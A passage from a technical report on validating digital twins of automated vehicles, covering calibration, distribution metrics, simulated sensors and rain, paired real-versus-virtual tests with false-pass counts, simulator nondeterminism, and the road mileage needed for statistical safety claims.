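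Calibration also compensates for errors from earlier steps. Suppose the team calibrates the program that gave 16.8 metres against real stops of 16.1 metres. The team will set the braking to about 6.3 m/s² instead of 6, and the twin will match the real stops at 50 km/h. If someone later shortens the time step to make the twin more accurate, the virtual car will stop in about 15.4 metres, 0.7 metres shorter than the real car, which creates a false pass.

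Only validation shows whether the model can predict measurements that were not used to fit it. The team should set these measurements aside before calibration, choosing whole test days or road surfaces instead of scattered readings. Two readings taken a hundredth of a second apart in the same stop are nearly identical, so a model that fits one will match the other even if the model is faulty. If the team then uses the validation data to improve the model, those data become calibration data, and the next validation needs new measurements.

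### Single values, time histories and distributions

The simplest comparison is between single values, such as the real and simulated stopping distances. It is easy to understand, but two errors can cancel out. A virtual car that starts braking 0.1 seconds too late and then brakes at 6.6 m/s² instead of 6 will stop in the right place from 50 km/h. From 80 km/h it will stop about 1.5 metres short of where the real car does.

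Engineers can find such errors by comparing time histories, for example the speeds of the real car and its twin throughout the stop. Correlation, one way to summarize the comparison, measures whether two curves have the same shape, so a twin that always brakes 10% harder than the real car can correlate perfectly with it. Some methods slide one curve along the other until they match best, which hides any delay. A team that uses either method should also report the size of the error and the time shift.

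Real stops vary even when the driver repeats the same test, because the tyres warm up and the car starts from a slightly different speed. If the twin includes this variation, engineers can compare the full distributions of simulated and real results, but few researchers do so. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 compared simulation directly with a matching real case. Only six studies of driving behaviour and five of vehicle dynamics used tests of the distance between distributions. Only four studies reported braking or deceleration as a measure of vehicle dynamics, although 17 reported acceleration.

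### The area validation metric

The area validation metric reduces a comparison of distributions to one number. For each distance x, let F(x) be the share of stops that were no longer than x. This is the cumulative distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The metric is the area between the curve for the real car and the curve for the twin:

d = ∫ |F_twin(x) − F_real(x)| dx

The result is in the same unit as the measurements, so engineers can compare it directly with a tolerance in metres. In an invented example, a team measures five stops from 50 km/h, runs the twin five times, and sorts both sets from shortest to longest:

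| Measured (m) | Simulated (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 | 22.2 | 0.6 |
| 23.1 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| 23.4 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| 23.9 | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| 24.3 | 23.7 | 0.6 |

At 23 metres, for example, the twin's curve has reached 60% and the real car's only 20%. When both sets contain the same number of runs, the area between the curves equals the average difference between the sorted values, which here is 3.0 ÷ 5 = 0.6 metres. If the team has derived a tolerance of 0.5 metres from its safety margin, the model fails.

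The area does not show whether a twin stops too early or too late. A twin that stopped 0.6 metres too late in every run would get the same result, although its errors would cause false alarms rather than false passes. The metric can also miss a poor match at the extremes. Suppose another twin always stops in 23.5 metres, the average of the measured stops. Its area is 0.48 metres, so it passes, yet one of the five real stops was 0.8 metres longer than the twin's. For a decision about pedestrians, the team should check the longest stops separately.

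Five runs are also too few to judge the twin's accuracy. The two averages differ by 0.6 metres, but the usual 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.5 metres, so the twin may have no bias or more than twice the measured bias. If stopping distances are normally distributed with the standard deviation seen here, about 0.6 metres, even a perfect twin would show an area of about 0.4 metres by chance and would fail the tolerance at least one time in six.

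Rare events are harder still. If one stop in 20 is unusually long, a set of five has a 77% chance of containing none. The team can easily run the twin thousands more times, but that adds no real stops. Five stops on one afternoon also share the same tyres, road surface and weather, so they are weak evidence about any other day.

### Whether realistic images make a valid sensor model

Engineers can validate a sensor model in two ways. They can compare its output with real sensor data directly, or they can run the detection software on both and compare the results. The first is more convenient, and researchers often do it with general image-similarity scores. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested whether such scores predict how driving software behaves. The study used two kinds of neural network to make simulated images look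 more real, then ran vehicle detection and lane keeping on paired simulated and real images. The existing scores did not consistently agree with the software's behavior. Scores tuned to each task agreed better, which suggests that a team needs a measure based on what its own software has to detect.

Two driving systems can also respond differently to the same images. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a safety test that uses images reconstructed from recorded drives, compared UniAD and VAD on real and reconstructed versions of the same sequences. UniAD detected objects almost equally well in both, while VAD's standard nuScenes detection score differed by about 3 points out of 100. In AETHER's reconstructions, described earlier, UniAD lost about 30% of its detection score on the recorded path. The two UniAD results come from different reconstruction methods and are only roughly comparable, but carrying over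 a validation result from one method to the other would clearly be unsafe. A team that retrains its detection software should likewise repeat the validation, even if the sensor model hasn't changed.

### Reway's comparison by day, at night and in rain

A stronger design is to drive a scenario on a track and then reproduce it in the laboratory with the same sensors. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*, did this for one scenario and two simulators. They ran production object-detection software on the real and simulated video and compared its performance by day, at night, in fog and in rain.

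Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues (2023) published a much larger set of such pairs in *TWICE Dataset*. They fitted a small electric car with a camera, radar and lidar and recorded 135 runs at the CARISSMA research institute's proving ground in Ingolstadt, Germany. They then produced 154 matching runs in the laboratory. The runs cover eight scenarios, in which the car meets another car, a truck, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Three of the scenarios follow tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme.

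| Condition | Track runs | Laboratory runs |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 | 47 |
| Night | 42 | 48 |
| Rain | 36 | 42 |
| Snow | 17 | 17 |

In the laboratory, the researchers fed the simulated scene to the camera system in two ways. In direct data injection, they sent the images to the computer by cable, bypassing the lens and image sensor. In over-the-air stimulation, a real camera filmed the scene on a high-resolution display. The real radar sat in a shielded chamber, where equipment altered its waves to imitate reflections from simulated objects. The researchers did not reproduce the lidar data, so the dataset cannot validate a lidar model. It also covers conditions unevenly, with only one pair of runs for a pedestrian in snow.

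Fabio Reway used track and laboratory runs of this kind to develop G, a metric that combines established perception measures into one indicator of the gap between real and simulated tests. The data are probably those in TWICE. Reway probably describes G in full in his doctoral dissertation at the FernUniversität in Hagen, which deals with in-the-loop tests of perception systems, according to TH Ingolstadt's *Congratulations on your doctorate*.

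In Reway's tests, G was mostly positive, meaning perception usually did worse in simulation than on the track. Over-the-air stimulation consistently gave a smaller gap than direct injection. Reway concludes that manufacturers may be justified in moving daytime tests into simulation, but that bad-weather tests still need real drives until the models of weather effects improve.

A simulation that understates perception performance is safer than one that overstates it, but "mostly positive" means that perception may have done better in simulation in some cases, which could produce a false pass. In a single indicator, a good result for one sensor or measure can also offset a poor result for another. An assessor would therefore need the size and sign of G for each sensor, scenario and condition.

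### Rainfall on the test track

The rain in the TWICE track runs came from sprinklers. The researchers measured the drop sizes and compared them with natural rain, but sprayed water can differ from rain in other ways too. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that a rain facility's intensity setting, in millimetres per hour, does not establish a usable test condition.

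In a rain facility set to drizzle, water was measured at 45 points under three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The average intensity along lengthwise paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. One car could therefore get about two and a half times as much rain as another driving through the same drizzle less than 2.4 metres away.

The drops also differed from those in natural rain, where bigger drops generally fall faster. Much of the sprayed water was small, slow drops, even at higher settings. Xia and colleagues compared the sizes and speeds of the drops at each point with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China, and scored each point for realism, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They then calculated an equivalent rainfall for each path, giving more weight to points with realistic drops.

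Finally, they placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the number and strength of its returns with recordings of a similar dummy in natural rain. If the returns differed, or if the drops were unrealistic, they widened the uncertainty for that path. Four of the six paths show how the criteria can conflict:

| Path | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism of drops | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
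| II | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 | Heavy but unrealistic |
| IV | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 | Recommended |
| V | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 | Realistic drops, but too many lidar returns |
| VI | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 | Recommended |

The measurements are good evidence that a nominal setting is not enough, but weaker evidence for the new scoring method. Ordinary measures of how evenly the water falls also favoured paths IV and VI, so the extra calculation did not change the choice. The path with the most realistic drops gave unrealistic lidar returns, which suggests the realism score misses something that affects lidar. The experiment also covered only one facility, one setting and one model of lidar.

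Other facilities have similar problems. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from CARISSMA's outdoor rain field, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced average intensities of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. In another facility, the number of lidar points returned from a target fell as the nominal intensity rose, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The researchers there attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles and the resulting spray.

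These errors can mislead anyone who validates a twin against a rain track. If the track is set to 50 mm/h but delivers 31, and the twin simulates 50, the twin will seem to underestimate the sensor's performance even if its sensor model is perfect. Engineers might then weaken the simulated rain until the results match, and the twin would overestimate performance in a real 50 mm/h downpour. To avoid this, the team should measure the rain's intensity and drops along the sensor's line of sight and enter those values in the twin.

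### Why valid models can make an invalid twin

The twin may fail validation even if every model passes its own, because errors that are acceptable in each model can add up, as they did in the earlier stopping example.

Testing each model alone does not reveal errors that arise in the connections between models. Suppose the sensor model and the vehicle model exchange data every 100 milliseconds. A detection calculated just after one exchange does not reach the vehicle model until the next, and at 50 km/h the car travels almost 1.4 metres during that delay.

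A connected model can also receive inputs it wasn't validated for. Engineers may have validated a brake model with firm, steady commands, while the driving software in the complete twin sends rapid on-and-off commands because the sensor model keeps losing track of a pedestrian. The brake model's validation report is still correct, but it does not apply to that run. The toolchain should therefore check each model's inputs against its validated range as the twin runs.

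The obvious solution is to validate the complete twin against the complete vehicle, but data for this are scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, and localization, steering or braking, and the driving computer were each missing from the reference used for comparison in more than half of them. Such an omission is not always a fault, since a study of camera images need not include brakes. But only 50 of the studies combined physical experiments with real reference content for the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle. Comparing whether the twin and the vehicle pass or fail the same tests is a further step.

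Suppliers' models are harder to check because they often arrive in compiled form, which the carmaker can run without seeing how the model works. The evidence of a model's credibility is usually the supplier's own report. The carmaker can still test the model on problems with known answers, halve the time step to see whether the results change, and compare its predictions with measurements that the supplier has never seen. A supplier that can't share its test data could at least let the carmaker's assessor inspect it.

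### Testing the proposed remedy

Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures the influence of single parameters, not of a whole model. Statistical methods that look for links between the models' inputs and outputs need only one run, but those reviewed in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* assume that the links are linear. The paper therefore takes an idea from neural network research, where researchers remove some neurons and see what changes. Removing the brake model would leave the vehicle model without an input, so the paper proposes, but does not test, replacing each model with a simpler or worse version and measuring the effect on the output that the decision depends on.

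In the stopping example, the virtual car has a margin of 6.9 metres. Replacing the brake model with a worse one, which brakes at 5.4 m/s² instead of 6, reduces the margin by 1.8 metres. Replacing the sensor model with one that detects the pedestrian at 27 metres instead of 30 reduces it by 3 metres, so the sensor model seems more important. But if the worse brake model allows only 5 m/s², the loss is 3.2 metres and the brake model seems more important. The ranking depends on how bad the replacement is, so each replacement should be about as wrong as the original model could plausibly be. Estimating that requires validation data, which the team lacks for a closed model from a supplier.

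The method can also miss the importance of models that back each other up. Suppose the car brakes when either its camera or its lidar detects the pedestrian, and both do so at 30 metres. If the team replaces the lidar model with one that detects the pedestrian at 20 metres, the car still brakes at 30 because of the camera. The same happens if the team replaces only the camera model, so it would conclude that neither model matters. But if rain reduces both detection ranges to 20 metres and the car needs 23 to stop, it hits the pedestrian. Engineers would have to replace models in pairs to find this. Ten models form 45 pairs, which is feasible to test in software, but there are soon too many larger groups to test.

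Li and colleagues have already made a version of the remedy work. They replaced parts of AETHER one at a time and found that traffic had the largest effect. They also repeated runs without replacing anything. Without that baseline, a team could mistake random variation for a model's effect.

Replacing a model with the real part can show both how much the twin depends on the model and whether the model is right, while replacing it with a worse model shows only how much the twin depends on it. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used real parts in this way, running hundreds of tests with matched roads and obstacles on a small-scale vehicle that had a real camera and lidar. Pure simulation understated how much real driving varies, because its vehicle dynamics were idealised. Using the real vehicle made the movements more realistic but did not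 remove the errors in perception. Inserting virtual objects into real sensor data gave the most realistic perception. A small vehicle's tyres and brakes don't show how large these errors would be in a full-size car, but a manufacturer could use the same sequence of tests to find which of its own models causes them.

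## Checking whether the twin and the real vehicle give the same test results

A release decision depends on whether the vehicle passes its tests, so the twin has to pass and fail the same tests as the real vehicle. Realistic images and accurate paths make this more likely but don't guarantee it. For example, even if the simulated path stays within 20 centimetres of the real one, the virtual car may clear a parked van by a few centimetres when the real car scrapes it.

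Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how a difference between simulation and reality may change the behaviour of the automated driving system (ADS), which may in turn change the test verdict. More realistic images may not affect the behaviour, but a small timing error can turn a collision into a pass if the car brakes at the last moment. Engineers can check the verdicts directly with paired tests, in which they run the same scenario on the real vehicle and in the twin.

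### How to run paired tests

1. Write down the pass criterion before the first run, for example that the car must stop at least half a metre before the pedestrian. Apply it to both sets of results with the same program.
2. Choose scenarios that fall within the twin's intended use and that nobody used to calibrate it. Include ordinary scenarios and a separate group close to the boundary between pass and fail.
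3. Run each scenario several times on the track and several times in the twin, with the same version of the driving software. Freeze the twin before anyone sees the track results.
4. Count false passes and false alarms separately, and look for the cause of every false pass.

Scenarios near the boundary reveal the most. The table below reuses the ten stopping distances from the earlier comparison of distributions, in which the twin's stops were 0.6 metres too short on average. It shows how often each car would hit a pedestrian detected at three different distances:

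| Distance at detection | Collisions of the real car | Collisions in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 23.3 m | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 20 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A team that tested only at 20 and 30 metres would find perfect agreement and conclude that the twin was reliable.

The team can locate the boundary roughly by moving the virtual pedestrian closer until the twin starts to report collisions. It should then run track tests on both sides of that point. If the team tests only the scenarios that the twin failed, because those are the ones engineers want to fix, it can find false alarms but no false passes, which occur only in scenarios that the twin passed.

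The twin will make more mistakes near the boundary than in ordinary driving, so the team should report the results for these two groups of scenarios separately. Neither set of results gives a failure rate for the road, because that rate also depends on how often each scenario occurs there.

### An example with 94% agreement

Suppose a team runs 200 paired tests. The real vehicle fails 10 of them. The twin finds 6 of those failures and also reports 8 failures that do not happen on the track:

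| | Real vehicle fails | Real vehicle passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin fails | 6 | 8 (false alarms) | 14 |
| Twin passes | 4 (false passes) | 182 | 186 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The twin and the vehicle give the same result in 188 of 200 tests (94%), but the twin misses 4 of the vehicle's 10 failures (40%). When failures are rare, overall agreement mostly measures how often the vehicle passes. A program that simulated nothing and reported a pass for every test would agree with the vehicle in 190 tests (95%).

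The twin's detection rate, the share of real failures it finds, is 60%. This estimate is based on only 10 failures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 26% to 88%. The twin would find six or more of ten failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 26%, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 88%. The team therefore can't tell whether the twin misses three-quarters of failures or one in eight. The false alarm rate is much more certain because it is based on 190 tests. The twin gave false alarms in 8 of them, or 4.2%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

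Only tests that the real vehicle fails can narrow the interval for the detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that a twin detects at least 90% of failures, the team needs 29 real failures, and the twin must detect all of them. At the failure rate in the example, that would take about 580 paired tests. If the team picks scenarios that the real vehicle fails half the time, about 58 tests are enough, but the result then applies only to scenarios of that kind.

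The team could also make the twin's pass rule stricter. Suppose that requiring an extra half-metre of clearance in the twin raises the detected failures from 6 to 8 and the false alarms from 8 to 20. Agreement falls from 94% to 89%, but the twin misses two real failures instead of four. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider stricter criteria appropriate where false passes have more serious consequences, provided that researchers report the additional false alarms. The team should choose the extra clearance using one set of paired tests and check it on another. Otherwise, the team may fit the rule to the four failures the twin happened to miss.

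### How researchers compare simulation with reality

Few published studies contain the information in that table. In their October 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues began with 4,195 publications from Scopus, a database of scientific literature. They removed 1,009 whose peer review they could not verify, then 2,899 they judged irrelevant and 52 surveys, which left 235 studies.

Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and the other 56 only measure it. Some validation or measurement is reported in 222 studies (94%), but only 61 use more than one of the four groups of metrics. Nine use at least three groups, and three use all four. Collision rates appear in 26 studies. Only eight report how often the system passes or fails, or how often it disengages and hands over control.

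Much of the survey concerns the difference between using real data to build a method and using it to test the method. For example, a team might reconstruct a street from a recorded drive and show that the rendered images match the recording. The team has then used real data both to build the street and to check the images, but it has not compared how a car drives in the reconstruction with how it drives on the real street.

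To capture this difference, the researchers classified six parts of each study twice, once for the proposed method and once for the reference used to evaluate it. The parts are the road scene, the other road users, perception, localization, the vehicle's movements and its control computer. The classification depends on what provides each part during a run, so a general-purpose simulator counts as simulated even if its developers tuned it with real measurements.

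Of the 1,410 resulting entries for the methods, 12.5% are real. For the references, 39% are real and 48% are missing. Both figures for real entries include recordings, which, as in any open-loop test, cannot show how the car's own steering would have changed the next image. References for the road scene and other road users came most often from existing datasets, and those for vehicle movement from a real vehicle. Fifteen of the 103 studies that only try to reduce the gap contain no substantive evaluation.

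These numbers describe publications and do not rank their quality. The researchers also could not determine how many studies trace a difference to a changed verdict. Manufacturers may have unpublished paired results. Outsiders cannot easily recalculate the verdicts because 80% of the surveyed studies released no code, data or other materials. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired runs with the full pass and fail table. They also suggest counting a virtual test as unresolved, instead of as a pass, when a plausible error in the twin could reverse the result.

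### Paired experiments on small and full-size cars

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car with its digital twin on an 11-metre indoor track. They tested three neural networks that keep the car in its lane using camera images. In normal conditions, the steering commands in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths were not, so comparing only the commands would have made the twin look accurate. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because of noisier images and the delay before its mechanical parts responded.

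The researchers then disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five levels of strength. They ran one lap for each combination of network, effect and strength in each setting, and scored failures by whether the car recovered and how far around the track it had got:

| Disturbance | Pairs | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
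| Blur, noise, weather and similar effects | 285 | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Patterns designed to mislead the network | 36 | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

For ordinary disturbances, the twin overestimated the vehicle's performance more often than it underestimated it. For deliberate attacks it never overestimated performance, and the researchers conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 36 pairs of simulated and real tests on one track, especially since one of the three networks failed 8 of its 12 attacks in the twin but passed all 12 in reality.

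The study also used the real car to repeat 86 disturbed laps that the virtual car had completed successfully. The real car left the road in 25 of them (29%), and 21 of these failures were severe, meaning that the car could not get back. To save track time, the researchers proposed repeating only the laps in which the network's steering uncertainty was higher than usual. This would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. The 4 missed failures were all severe. The researchers report them as 5% of all 86 laps, but they are 19% of the 21 severe failures.

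The results are hard to attribute to the twin alone because Stocco and colleagues trained each network separately on real and virtual images, so the software was not identical in the real and virtual tests. They also ran each disturbed lap only once, so it is unclear how many disagreements were due to chance.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* avoids both problems by running the same software several times in each setting. It used a small car and two kinds of driving software. End-to-end software turns camera images directly into steering, while modular software first locates obstacles with lidar and then plans a path. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure:

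| Software and course | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data | Real car and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles in and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

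On the same course, the simulator gave false alarms for one kind of software and false passes for the other. In an unfamiliar room, it gave false passes for the software that had previously triggered false alarms. A team therefore can't measure its twin's bias once and apply the same correction to every version of its software.

On an easier course with obstacles on straight sections, both kinds of software passed all 40 runs, in every setting. The results agreed perfectly, but because no run failed, they cannot be used to judge how the simulator handles failures.

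To find the cause of the modular software's failures, the researchers gave it the obstacles' exact positions. The real and simulated cars then each passed all eight runs, so the fault lay in perception. Both passed even though the simulated car turned left in a circle 45% tighter than the real one, an error that a check of the vehicle model would have flagged as serious.

The number of runs is small. If the modular software were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 runs and 4 of 8 would still occur about one time in 13. Failures can also differ when their counts are equal. With simulated sensor data, the real car failed at a different obstacle from the one it hit in the fully real test. Engineers who fixed the fault they saw with simulated data might have left the fault from the fully real test in place.

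*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated and track tests of a full-size car, using a twin of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Software varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. The researchers then ran both safe and unsafe cases on the track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one that ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

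Those fractions correspond to 5 in 8 and 14 in 15, so there were probably few runs. They are also shares of the twin's results rather than of the real failures, so they are not detection rates. In the example of 200 tests, 98% of the tests passed in the twin also pass on the track, even though the twin misses 40% of real failures. A developer who reports the share of virtual passes that were also real passes should also report how many of the real failures the twin found.

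### When simulators disagree

If a test passes in one simulator and fails in another, at least one of the simulators must be wrong about the real vehicle. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. They connected both to the same pedestrian warning system and used a simple scene in which one person crosses a straight street from the right.

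A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find collisions and near misses. A near miss was a gap of 1 metre or less, or a time to collision of half a second or less. Either event counted as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. The search found dangerous cases in both simulators, but the results did not support the same explanation of when the system fails. The only consistent finding was that violations were likely above 72 km/h. The researchers suspect that the simulators' models of movement and their ready-made sensors contributed to the differences.

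PreScan exchanged data with the warning system directly, while Pro-SiVIC sent messages every 40 milliseconds, and the system missed about one in five. The team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result. This worked for their measurements, but a team that cares about rare failures should also keep the less common results.

Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) develops the idea by prioritizing tests that have the same outcome in different simulators, assuming those results are more reliable. This is sensible when developers are looking for faults to investigate, but riskier for a release decision, because two simulators that both leave out the effect of rain on lidar will give the same false pass.

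*Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the simulators BeamNG and Udacity and checked their predictions against the twin of a small car, which is itself a simulator. To support the twin's accuracy, the paper cites earlier evidence that three lane-keeping networks steered the twin and the real car similarly. Steering also matched in the experiment by Stocco and colleagues, but the paths and many of the outcomes did not. Comparing several simulators can reveal that a test result is uncertain, but finding out which result is right requires a test on a real vehicle.

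### When repeated runs give different results

Two runs with identical settings can also end differently. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured how far vehicles and pedestrians strayed from their paths when the CARLA simulator repeated a test, and found significant variation. Osikowicz and colleagues later found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA could change outcome between runs, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). They attribute this to unintended effects in the simulator, such as those caused by bugs and by the software that draws the images.

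The driving software can also behave differently between runs. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and could not fully reproduce many of the failures it found, mainly because Apollo behaved differently each time. The simulator also slowed down as the number of tests grew, so later tests may not have run under the same conditions as earlier ones. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) identifies two more causes of inconsistent results, variations in processing time and delays in messages between programs.

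Engineers should remove variation caused by simulator bugs but keep variation that the real vehicle also has, such as changes in processing time. Removing this second kind would make the twin look more consistent than the car. Fixing every random setting makes a run repeatable, which helps engineers find faults, but that run shows only one way the scenario could turn out.

Researchers sometimes discard tests whose outcomes change between runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason, depending on how it defined a failure. This gave cleaner data for training a program to select tests. Discarding them would harm a paired comparison of the twin and the real vehicle, because a scenario that the car sometimes fails is close to the boundary between passing and failing, where the twin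 most needs checking.

Random variation also makes a single pair of runs weak evidence of whether the twin matches the real car. If the real car and a perfect twin each fail a scenario with probability p, the results of one run of each will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.1. Engineers should therefore repeat each scenario and compare how often the car and the twin fail.

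Teams also need a rule for turning several runs into one verdict, for example that a scenario fails if any run fails. They must then use the same number of runs for the car and its twin. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing on any run. Five track runs will include at least one failure 67% of the time, while 100 virtual runs almost certainly will. A team that compared these verdicts would wrongly find a mismatch about a third of the time, even with a perfect twin.

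### Putting the real vehicle in the loop

Vehicle-in-the-loop tests can narrow the gap between simulation and road testing. Instruments measure the real car's position, and the simulator moves a virtual car to the same place and calculates what its sensors would receive there. The driving software chooses a command, the real car carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

*A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built with one-tenth-scale cars. The cars drive in a 7-by-3-metre laboratory that represents a virtual neighbourhood of 70 by 30 metres with junctions, crossings and pedestrians. Users can replace any physical car with a virtual one to add traffic without buying more cars. The simulator can also publish the pedestrians' positions directly. If a controller relies on those positions, stopping correctly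 at every crossing does not show that the car could have detected the pedestrians itself.

Mixed reality goes further by keeping the real sensor data and adding only some virtual objects. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, software drew virtual obstacles over the real camera image. For lidar, it kept the shorter of the real and virtual distances at each point. Mixed reality was the only setting that reproduced the real car's failure counts in all three rows of the table above. The average lidar position error of the virtual obstacles grew with distance, from 3 cm at 40 cm to 12 cm at 160 cm.

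Virtual objects inserted into real sensor data also need simulated weather effects. If a team adds a virtual pedestrian to lidar data recorded in rain, the rain will have weakened the returns from the road and buildings, but the pedestrian's returns will be too strong unless the sensor model weakens them as well. Without that correction, the test could produce the same false pass as a full simulation, even though the car, sensor and rain are real.

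VP-AutoTest, a platform from researchers at Tongji and Jilin universities in China, combines more real and virtual parts on a full-size test site. Its 14 automated cars can share the road with dummies, human drivers and remotely controlled vehicles with foam bodies. A traffic simulator adds virtual vehicles, and people in driving simulators can control others. The cars receive the virtual vehicles' positions as data, so these tests check how the cars make decisions and move, but not whether they can detect those vehicles.

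| Test setup | Real | Still simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Vehicle and its movements | Scene, other road users and sensor data |
| Mixed reality | Vehicle, its movements and most of the sensor data | Inserted objects and their effect on the sensors |
| VP-AutoTest | Vehicle, its movements and some road users | Background traffic, which reaches the car as a list of positions |

To assess the platform's credibility, *VP-AutoTest* drove five scenarios in reality, with human drivers in the other cars, and then recreated them with virtual traffic. It compared positions, speeds and accelerations after aligning the two recordings in time and compressing them into a few combined variables. The correlations were between 0.985 and 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match. Motion oscillated more on the platform than in reality, which the paper attributes to communication delays and simplified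 models of the background vehicles.

The study does not report whether the car passed or failed the same scenarios in both settings. Its alignment method stretches and compresses time to make two recordings match, so it can hide a late reaction. The results support the claim that traffic on the platform moves much as it does in reality, but they include no detection rate or count of false passes.

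Other comparisons also focus on similarity. Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022), in *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions*, recreated real test drives in simulation and scored how similarly the vehicle behaved. Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026), in *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, compared simulated and physical regulatory tests of driver assistance on measures such as brake response time and the gap between vehicles, and proposed correlation thresholds for replacing physical tests. Such a threshold would be more convincing if paired tests had shown that vehicles rarely fail a physical test after passing it in a simulation that meets the threshold.

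A matching verdict may not be enough either, as one experiment on the Chinese platform shows. Three real and three virtual vehicles crossed a junction using a cooperative driving method that had worked well in simulation. All six crossed safely, so a simple pass criterion would have shown agreement. But one real car slowed more gently than its simulated counterpart, and another car braked to a sudden stop in the middle of the junction. That stop might have caused a collision if a vehicle had been close behind, so the pass criterion should also cover hard braking.

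The platform can also use simulation to judge whether a safety driver needed to take over. The simulator continues from the moment of the takeover with the software still driving. In one example at a T-junction, the safety driver took over and gave way to an oncoming car. In the simulation, the software turned first and the other car slowed down to let it through. *VP-AutoTest* treats this as evidence that the takeover was unnecessary. But the real driver of the other car never faced that choice, so the verdict depends entirely on how the traffic model simulates other drivers. If simulated drivers give way when real ones would not, the platform will record a false pass. No paired test will reveal the error, because the takeover prevented the real outcome.

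## Combining virtual and road tests into an estimate of failure rates

Paired tests show how often the twin and the vehicle agree in chosen scenarios, but not how often the vehicle will fail on the road. Engineers can estimate that rate by driving a long way and counting the failures. For rare failures, the distances are so long that researchers have looked for ways to replace some of the driving with simulation.

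### The distance that road tests alone require

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate r per mile and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is then e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in ISO 21448 that uses the same rule. In that example, the vehicle must drive −ln(α) ÷ A without failing, where A is the highest acceptable failure rate and α is the chance of passing a vehicle whose rate is only just above A.

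In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless vehicle does no worse, a team needs 3.0 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death. It needs more if it allows for deaths during the test:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

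The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If someone dies after 200 million miles, the team can't simply move down a row and extend the test, because each extension gives an unsafe vehicle another chance to pass by luck.

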